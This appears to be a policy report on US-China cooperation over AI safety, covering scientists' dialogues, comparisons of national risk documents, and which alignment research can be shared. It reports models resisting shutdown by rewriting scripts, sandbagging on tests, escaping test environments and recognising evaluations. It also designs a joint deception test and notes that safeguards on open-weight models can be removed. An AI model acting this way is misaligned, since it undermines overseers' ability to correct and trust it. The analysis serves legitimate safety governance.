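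The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt most directly with alignment. The title of its Chinese text translates roughly as "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". Human control is a separate safeguard because it lets people stop or correct even a misaligned system. The scientists wrote, with examples, that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They described deception as something researchers had observed, whereas in Beijing they had treated it mostly as something to prevent.

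The Shanghai signatories asked that developers be required to test advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They asked countries to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked developers to design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Verifiability matters because no inspector could check a rule against gaining power "unduly". The signatories did not claim to have a method for aligning AI systems.

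The scientists met for the fifth time at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and shifted their focus from AI systems that misbehave to people who misuse them. The full text of their statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They predicted that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They said the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

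The London text is harder on Chinese companies than it may look, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The scientists argued that delays are particularly important for such models, and they wanted their developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Yao and Zhang signed anyway. The signatories also wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, some developers had probably built the ability that the Beijing red line on cyberattacks was meant to forbid.

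### Other channels and contacts between companies

Some unofficial contact takes place in public. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It reported that Dawn Song of Berkeley explained there how easily deliberate attacks defeat existing alignment methods, then joined a roundtable with Shao Jing, who leads large-model safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another speaker proposed spending 10 percent of AI research effort on safety, less than a third of what the IDAIS scientists had asked for. The conference has become a hub for smaller policy meetings, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended the day before the 2025 conference opened.

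Other channels leave little for outsiders to examine. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to the author note to Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few scientists could get a meeting like the one Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had with Xi in 2023. Kissinger discussed AI risks and stressed the need for high-level cooperation, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

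Employees of American and Chinese AI companies have also signed the same texts. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), among the Venice signatories. Bowman and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, signed the Shanghai text. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed the Beijing red lines.

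These signatures show that people from competing laboratories have discussed dangerous models together, but don't commit the laboratories to anything. If Anthropic discovered a new way for models to escape a test, no published IDAIS text would require it to warn Zhipu.

### Did officials take their ideas from the experts?

The best-known claim of influence concerns the 2024 nuclear statement. Kahl told the Brookings webinar that the teams were "proud to say" Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle the dialogue had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, who founded the Minderoo Foundation, went further and traced the leaders' progress to the glossary's publication. The timing is consistent with these claims, because Brookings published the teams' agreement months before the leaders met in Lima.

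But the United States had already committed to the principle in 2022 and urged China to do the same. Kahl had worked for the administration that made the commitment, so the American participants may have taken the idea from the government. It is plausible that the talks still helped in Beijing by giving Chinese experts time to examine the principle and tell officials it was safe to accept. However, neither Kahl nor Forrest pointed to an official, a paper or a meeting that connected the dialogue to the leaders' decision.

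Supporters also say that unofficial (Track 2) talks laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments, in the words of an article in China-US Focus. The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 makes this hard to accept in full. Hass called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent nine rounds learning how to prepare such a conversation, but the officials either did not know what the teams had learned or did not use it.

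Some ideas in the IDAIS statements had appeared in official texts first. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Three months after he spoke, the scientists at Ditchley asked for rapid shutdown procedures. Wasil and Durgin quote China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, which in early 2024 told providers of generative AI to watch for models that could deceive humans or copy or modify themselves. This closely resembles the Beijing red lines, but the committee had probably chosen its wording before the scientists met in March, because standards take months to draft.

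In other cases, experts raised a concern before officials did. IDAIS scientists had been warning about the loss of control over AI since 2023. Xi referred to it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* calls the first known time he had done so. However, DigiChina found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested that they are also thinking about preserving human judgement and power in general.

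The agreement to set up an incident channel is the closest match between an expert proposal and government action. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao proposed emergency contact points between the two countries' agencies on 3 September 2026. That month American officials proposed a system for reporting incidents, and both governments accepted it within days. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given everyone the same reason to want such a channel, and governments have known about crisis hotlines since the Cold War. No public evidence shows that the Americans took the idea from a Chinese scholar.

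The similarities to the London statement may also have a common cause, the release of Mythos in April 2026, which alarmed both scientists and officials. A month after the scientists warned about non-state actors, Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep powerful models away from such actors. In July, WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Tsinghua posted the London text only on 27 May, after the leaders had met in Beijing, so it is uncertain whether American officials had seen it.

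There is better evidence that the ideas reached officials. After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The Shanghai group held similar meetings. These accounts come from the organisers, and the enthusiasm may have been politeness towards a visiting Nobel laureate.

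Chinese experts who took part in the international discussion also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

### The sceptics' case

People who attend a meeting about catastrophic AI risk usually believe in the risk already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other experts think. Members of the more mixed Brookings-Tsinghua group disagreed. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and Xiao said Chinese scientists were fiercely debating this among themselves.

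The same people also appear in several channels. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Song and Meserole sit on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of priorities for safety research. Five statements signed by overlapping groups are weaker evidence of agreement than five from separate groups.

Xiao accepts that the pool is too small and blames politics. Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and some worry that attending a technical discussion could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Engineers at leading laboratories are among those with the most to lose by attending.

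Another objection is that Chinese participants are too close to the state to speak independently. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. When a Chinese expert agrees to a red line, outsiders can't easily tell whether the expert believes in it or knows that the government has no objection. But an expert with no official connections would have little chance of getting the idea adopted. Americans have such ties too, as Kahl's career shows, but they can criticise their government in public at much less risk.

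Sceptics also point out that nobody in these meetings can commit a government, and participants agree. R. David Edelman, who has worked in government, told Brookings that Track 2 can never have more access than official talks and can at best contribute better ideas. He said officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element" and rely on outsiders to do that work. Xiao made a similar case in the 2025 webinar, saying that scholars should study in advance any subject that governments are not ready to discuss directly.

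This reply explains why officials might need such work, but it doesn't show that they read it. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that official talks provide a "green light from the top in China" that scholars cannot, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that permission, a Chinese laboratory that wanted to compare safety tests with an American one would have to guess whether its government approved.

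Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event, suggested that technical exchanges could be useful without binding promises. Engineers could compare how they test models that behave differently when they detect a test, or how they build sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that models cannot escape. A Chinese engineer who learned of a weakness in a common sandbox design, for example, could fix it the following week without waiting for the two governments to reach an agreement.

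## On which AI risks do American and Chinese documents agree?

Documents that governments and companies publish for domestic readers provide evidence of each country's concerns, regardless of who attends a dialogue. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 of these documents and found that the two countries recognise many of the same risks but agree less about how to govern them.

The researchers collected thirty Chinese and fourteen American documents in April 2024 and finished their analysis that June. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. They left out international declarations, court rulings and local rules such as California's, because they wanted to see how each country sets national priorities for its own audience.

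The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages that mentioned any of eight risks or thirteen approaches to governance. Most of the categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. A passage could carry several labels, so a rule that made companies test chatbots for racial bias would count under both bias and evaluation. This produced 430 labelled passages, 241 of them Chinese.

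The researchers then graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" that the two sides shared some ideas but differed in important ways, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited user transparency; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
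| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; models that are hard to interpret or explain; failure under unusual conditions (lack of robustness) | New rules and institutions; watermarking and other technical measures; model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls (limits on chips or data); liability; pilots and testbeds |

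American and Chinese documents differ greatly on some of the topics graded moderate. American documents favored outside auditors for their independence, while a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba presented them as an option for companies that cannot do the testing themselves. On explainability, Chinese authors mostly described the opacity of AI as an inherent problem, while American authors were more hopeful about governing it.

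### Agreement on transparency but not on privacy

Limited user transparency means that people don't know what went into a decision or lack important facts about the system they are using. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called transparency a foundation of accountability in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk. In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 asked AI providers to disclose facts about their models, and regulations from 2021 require online services to tell users the rules they use to recommend content.

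The documents agree more about this problem than about its remedy, so officials in both countries can accept that users know too little but disagree about what a company must tell them. Chinese law requires a video app to explain its recommendations, but the NIST framework is voluntary. Siddiqui and colleagues also graded overlap as weak on information disclosure, which covers rules about who must give outsiders, including the public, information about an AI system.

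Privacy was the only one of the eight risks with a weak grade. The researchers gave little explanation for it because they discussed only the strong and moderate results in detail. They found that American documents, particularly President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, put more emphasis on technologies that let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, suggest a reason on the Chinese side: control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, with data privacy playing a supplementary part.

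However, the grade may exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers did not include China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, and acknowledged that they could have missed common ground there. Their result covers only documents about AI, and other laws on personal data also matter for policing.

### How far to trust the grades

The two halves of the sample differ in both size and sources. Thirteen Chinese company documents supplied 115 passages, but the three American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, supplied only 22. Nine documents from the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order. The study therefore largely compares the Biden administration with a mixture of Chinese companies and officials. The Chinese sample also included two widely discussed draft AI laws that the state had not adopted.

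Two of the researchers independently graded each case of overlap, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They did not calculate a formal measure of how often their independent grades matched, so readers cannot tell whether a moderate grade was obvious or nearly came out as weak.

American policy has since changed. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden administration's requirement that developers submit powerful models for safety review (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Siddiqui and colleagues noted that Biden's order had been revoked but did not regrade the documents. They expected American policy to stay fairly steady on standards and national security.

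They recommended that the two governments discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Bessent raised similar subjects in 2026. They wanted separate technical talks on the reliability of commercial products. They also cautioned that the subjects with the most common ground are not necessarily the most valuable to discuss.

### Which grades would change now?

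Newer documents allow a rough update of the grades. The main American ones are the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In China, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and replaced it a year later with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The judgements below are estimates, because nobody has repeated the full coding.

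Overlap on dangerous capabilities would probably rise from moderate to strong, at least for cyberattacks and weapons. In 2024 the researchers found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more American discussion of it. TC260's position has since changed considerably. The first version of its framework, in September 2024, already included the risk that a future system could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer report that in version 2.0 the drafters warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and proposed emergency controls to stop a system in extreme situations.

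Version 3.0 describes some of this as already happening. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately did worse on a test after recognising that they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. It lists inadequate alignment during training as a reason safety mechanisms fail. According to the document, AI's ability to improve itself shows a "self-accelerating trend", in the English wording given in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

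American policy has also begun to address these dangers. The Action Plan called for government testing of frontier models for cyber risks and risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The June 2026 order set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as a turn towards pre-deployment testing for an administration that had mostly been deregulating.

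But the order's section on testing covers only cyber abilities, not whether a model would resist being switched off. TC260's framework is now more explicit about loss of control than the order is, whereas in 2024 the American documents were more explicit than the Chinese ones.

Overlap on weak cybersecurity would probably rise too. Siddiqui and colleagues found only two American documents on the general security of AI-related systems, while Chinese authors gave it more attention. Most of the June order is about defending computer systems, and it gives the Treasury a leading role in a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Each government may still see the other's models as the danger. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could seriously threaten Chinese infrastructure.

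The grade for licensing and registration would probably also fall, because the overlap depended partly on a rule in Biden's order that developers report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Chinese providers of services that could mobilise public opinion had to file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The grade for bias would probably drop to weak as well, because Biden's order had supplied much of the American material on it and the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. TC260 still lists algorithmic discrimination among the risks of AI.

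Agreement on privacy would still be graded weak. TC260 warns of unlawful collection of personal data, leaks of data stored in a model's parameters, and false statements about individuals, but the June order does not mention personal privacy. Agreement on explainability would probably still be graded moderate. TC260 treats poor explainability as a fault that makes errors hard to trace, and the Action Plan proposed research into interpretability. Agreement on user transparency might still be graded strong because that grade rests on the NIST framework, although the June order adds nothing to it.

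Input controls would also stay weak, and the two countries' positions on them now conflict openly. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to AI safety, under supply-chain security. A negotiator who proposed chip limits as a safety measure would be asking China to accept something its own framework lists as a risk.

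None of these four documents directly binds developers, but the Chinese frameworks may lead to binding duties sooner. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory. In guidelines issued in May 2026, Chinese regulators already told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

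### Texts that both governments have supported

The two governments agree more readily in international texts, which Siddiqui and colleagues did not grade. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. In the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, the signatories warned of risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness.

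In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. It describes safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as "explainable" and "privacy-preserving", among other qualities. Both governments have therefore endorsed alignment, explainability and privacy as general aims. Neither text is a treaty, and a government can endorse privacy at the United Nations without changing what its agencies or companies may do with personal data. This probably explains why privacy appears in both texts even though the two countries' domestic documents overlap only weakly on it.

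Support for such texts has also been uneven. At the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company pledges. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

### What does a "safety" test check?

The word "safety" can cover different duties. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and translators have used each in the title of the same TC260 standard on generative AI. That standard, from early 2024, contains both the warning about models that deceive people or copy themselves and an instruction for providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. A national standard with the same basic title, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity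 Technology* (2025), took effect that November.

The difference affects how testers treat a dangerous subject such as chemistry. Biden's order called for testers to assess how much AI would help someone make a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already do using the internet. In 2024 a Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals under "content security", the heading it also used for gambling and pornography. A model that repeats a banned recipe found in ordinary textbooks would probably fail the Chinese test, but it might pass the American one because it gave the user nothing new. A model that avoids every forbidden phrase while helping a trained chemist fix a failed reaction could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

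The institute later renamed its category to refer to "bottom lines" or "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues saw the two countries' evaluations converging. But if the governments now promise each other to test models for safety before release, a Chinese company could comply by improving its filter for political content, and an American company by testing its models' hacking skills. A promise to check whether a model can break out of a sealed test environment would leave much less room for misunderstanding.

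## Which alignment research can the two countries share safely?

Neither government wants AI systems that it cannot direct. If an agent built by a Chinese company ignored an order to stop and copied itself to rented servers abroad, Beijing would worry as much as Washington. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, counts loss of control among the risks that no country can deal with alone. A method that made models easier to direct would benefit both countries, whichever one invented it.

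Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

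Alignment methods are harder than warhead locks to separate from the technology they make safe. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. For example, a method that kept a coding agent to its instructions throughout a ten-hour task would make the agent less likely to delete files it had been told to leave alone. The developer could also sell the agent for longer jobs, and an army could use it to plan supply routes.

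Whether research is safe to share also depends on whose instructions the model follows. According to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. An American researcher who helped a Chinese laboratory make its models obey rules more reliably might therefore help it censor more reliably. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but describes parts of the Chinese state's approach to safety as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The risk of aiding censorship is a strong objection to sharing training methods, but a weaker one to sharing ways to find out whether a model lies to its testers.

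### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a participating country. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid. It could also give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). They then examine four areas of research for these risks.

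Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Checking a claim does not make the model more capable, so most of this work would neither advance AI nor help a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let other countries observe their territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The greater risks are exposed secrets and sabotage. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre would also see its security systems, and a partner who helped write the checking software could hide a flaw in it that let their own country cheat. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make such sabotage harder.

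Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, mostly cover what people already know, so a rival learns little from helping to draft one, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The main danger is that states and companies use standards to favour their own interests. One suggested protocol would set a common definition of an AI incident and specify who must tell whom about it and in how much detail. The new incident channel still lacks such a definition. Another is a standard for protecting model weights from theft, which companies could write together without revealing their own defences.

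Sharing infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that safety researchers use, is risky because it has so many uses. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to develop a harmful system, or tamper with the software that everyone runs on it. Simple testing tools carry less risk, and the British government's AI institute has already published one, called Inspect. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, a report from the World Internet Conference goes further, proposing shared evaluation tools and testing platforms to support early warnings across borders. The conference has close ties to China's internet regulator.

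Sharing evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, can reveal more than it seems to. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A tester who shares a new technique may therefore help a rival improve its models. A precise test of hacking skill also gives developers a training target, and writing one may require knowledge of real weaknesses in a country's networks. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

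Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation, although they don't advise against trying the harder two. They base this on argument rather than trials, and they did not set out to compare the benefits. This matters because the safest work may also be the least useful. For example, two governments could spend a year writing a protocol that only records what both already do. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so they may also have underrated some risks that Beijing would see. Chinese officials might suspect, for instance, that an American device for verifying chip use could also switch the chips off.

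Part of Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release would be harder to carry out safely. Officials could treat the plan as a protocol and discuss when companies should test, who should see the results and which results should delay a release. But if they compared how they test for hacking skill, they would be sharing evaluation methods in one of the most sensitive fields. They can hardly avoid such tests, because the United States wants to keep criminals and terrorists from using powerful models for attacks.

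MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, still want testing methods to be a key part of the exchange. They propose that each side share its practices without asking for anything in return, so that neither side's safety work depends on the other's concessions. This would avoid a long negotiation, but each government could hold back its best tests, possibly without the other ever knowing.

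### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from the two countries already have a common list of problems to work on. In April 2025, scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts the problems into three groups. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do and build it to meet that specification. Control covers ways to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves. The groups work as layers of defence, so if training leaves a model misaligned, testing may reveal the fault before release, or monitoring may reveal it afterwards.

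The scientists also pointed to research that rivals have reason to share because it protects everyone and gives no one much commercial advantage. All three groups include alignment research, but the risks of sharing vary within each. For example, a method for specifying goals could make a commercial agent more useful, while a standard for recording the agent's actions probably would not.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties recognise common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus is coordination, because it helps American and Chinese laboratories choose related problems without having to show each other their work. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence, is similar. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China,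 advised on the latest edition (Bengio, 2026).

### A joint test for deception

The two countries could reasonably start by collaborating on a test of whether models deceive their evaluators. Scientists from both countries have called such deception a red line, and TC260 has described models that deliberately did worse on tests. Developing the test would also require no secret knowledge of weapons or computer networks.

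Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one agree on a test in which a model attempts 200 arithmetic problems, then 200 similar ones after reading a memo saying that the company will restrict any model scoring above 60 percent. A model that gets 95 percent right without the memo and 58 percent with it has probably done badly on purpose.

The institutes would first have to agree on what counts as deception, since a model may also make more mistakes because a long memo distracts it. To account for this, they could add a round with an irrelevant memo of the same length and count only the extra fall in the score when the memo threatens restrictions. Each institute would write its own memos to the shared design, and laboratories would run the test on their own computers.

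| Item | Exchange it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of deception and scoring rule | Yes | Otherwise the two sets of results would measure different things |
| Test design, such as the rounds and types of memo | Yes | It does not make a model more capable |
| Summary results, such as scores in each round | Yes | They show how common the problem is but not how the model works |
| Exact wording of the memos | Only after the test | A developer could train a model to recognise them |
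| Prompts that draw out dangerous abilities | No | Attackers could use them, and a rival could learn from them |
| Weights of closed models, and privileged access to them | No | A partner could copy the model or tamper with it |

Good results would still be hard to interpret. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model often recognised it was being tested ("evaluation awareness") on some standard tests, including one for resisting shutdown. A model that recognises the memo as a test may answer honestly only because it is being watched. Evaluators could look for signs of this in its written reasoning, if it produces any.

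The laboratories could also cheat. One might test a better-behaved model than the one it sells, or repeat the test until it got a result it liked. Some verification research aims to develop audits that prove a reported result is accurate, which could help. Open-weight models are simpler to check, because the American institute could download the Chinese model and run the test again. The Chinese institute could send the questions to a closed American model through the developer's paid service, if it had access. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol among the models it compared with DeepSeek's.

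### What Chinese laboratories do

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, put the output at nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months. Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These counts do not measure the papers' quality. Bucknall and colleagues found, in data ending in 2022, that American researchers working without foreign co-authors still did a large majority of AI safety research. China had been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017.

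Chinese researchers also build on Western work. At a research event described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, presenters credited earlier work by METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and others. Less Chinese work seems to reach Western researchers, although Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Since so much alignment research is already public, an official exchange limited to published methods would add little risk. It would mainly help Americans learn about Chinese work.

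Chinese companies publish much less about the safety of their own models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The total also includes models from 2021, when fewer people expected such tests.

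One explanation, from Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, is that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and the regulators who write those rules care most about content. According to an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

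However, Chinese institutions have begun to test for more than forbidden content. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a major state-backed testing institution has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark and that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety.

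In the most detailed recent test of a Chinese model, Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work but could not change the findings, which Concordia AI published in November 2026. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

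The alignment results were less reassuring. In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The model often recognised tests of this kind, so neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour in ordinary use. The problem extends beyond DeepSeek. Concordia AI monitored frontier models in early 2026 and reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

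American developers vary too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment, but the American company xAI failed, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The leading American companies have also begun to slow some of their work. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training of an internal model to meet safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December, which deals mainly with when to release a model.

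### Safeguards on open-weight models

DeepSeek's guardrails run on the company's servers, so people who download the weights get only whatever restraint the developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons. Anyone who has the weights can remove this restraint by training the model further, for example on thousands of exchanges in which it complies with such requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes this as a risk that existing rules and safeguards cannot contain.

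A model's safety training can be weak protection even if nobody retrains it. When Concordia AI attacked DeepSeek's model with prompts that adapted to its refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points.

Both countries could gain from research on safeguards that are hard to remove. MacCarthy and Schonander call the alignment of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. Airbnb and Pinterest already use Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), so Americans would benefit if those models became harder to misuse. Researchers could compare ways to keep dangerous biology out of training data, as the IDAIS scientists recommended in London, or ways to train models so that their refusals are harder to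 undo. Leaving out dangerous knowledge is unlikely to strengthen a rival's model. Sharing the best methods for breaking safeguards would be riskier, because criminals could use them on downloaded copies that developers can't fix.

China would be much less willing to accept limits on release. Chinese companies have spread their technology abroad through their open models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua presents these models as a way for poorer countries to build their own services and keep control of their data. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Such pressure would also contradict American policy, since the Trump administration's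 AI Action Plan encourages open models for their "geostrategic value".

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, but asks what might change their minds about future models. Hacking ability is one possibility. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Delaying such a model's release by a few months could give defenders time to fix the flaws it finds, but the ability would not stay unavailable for long if another developer released a similar model.

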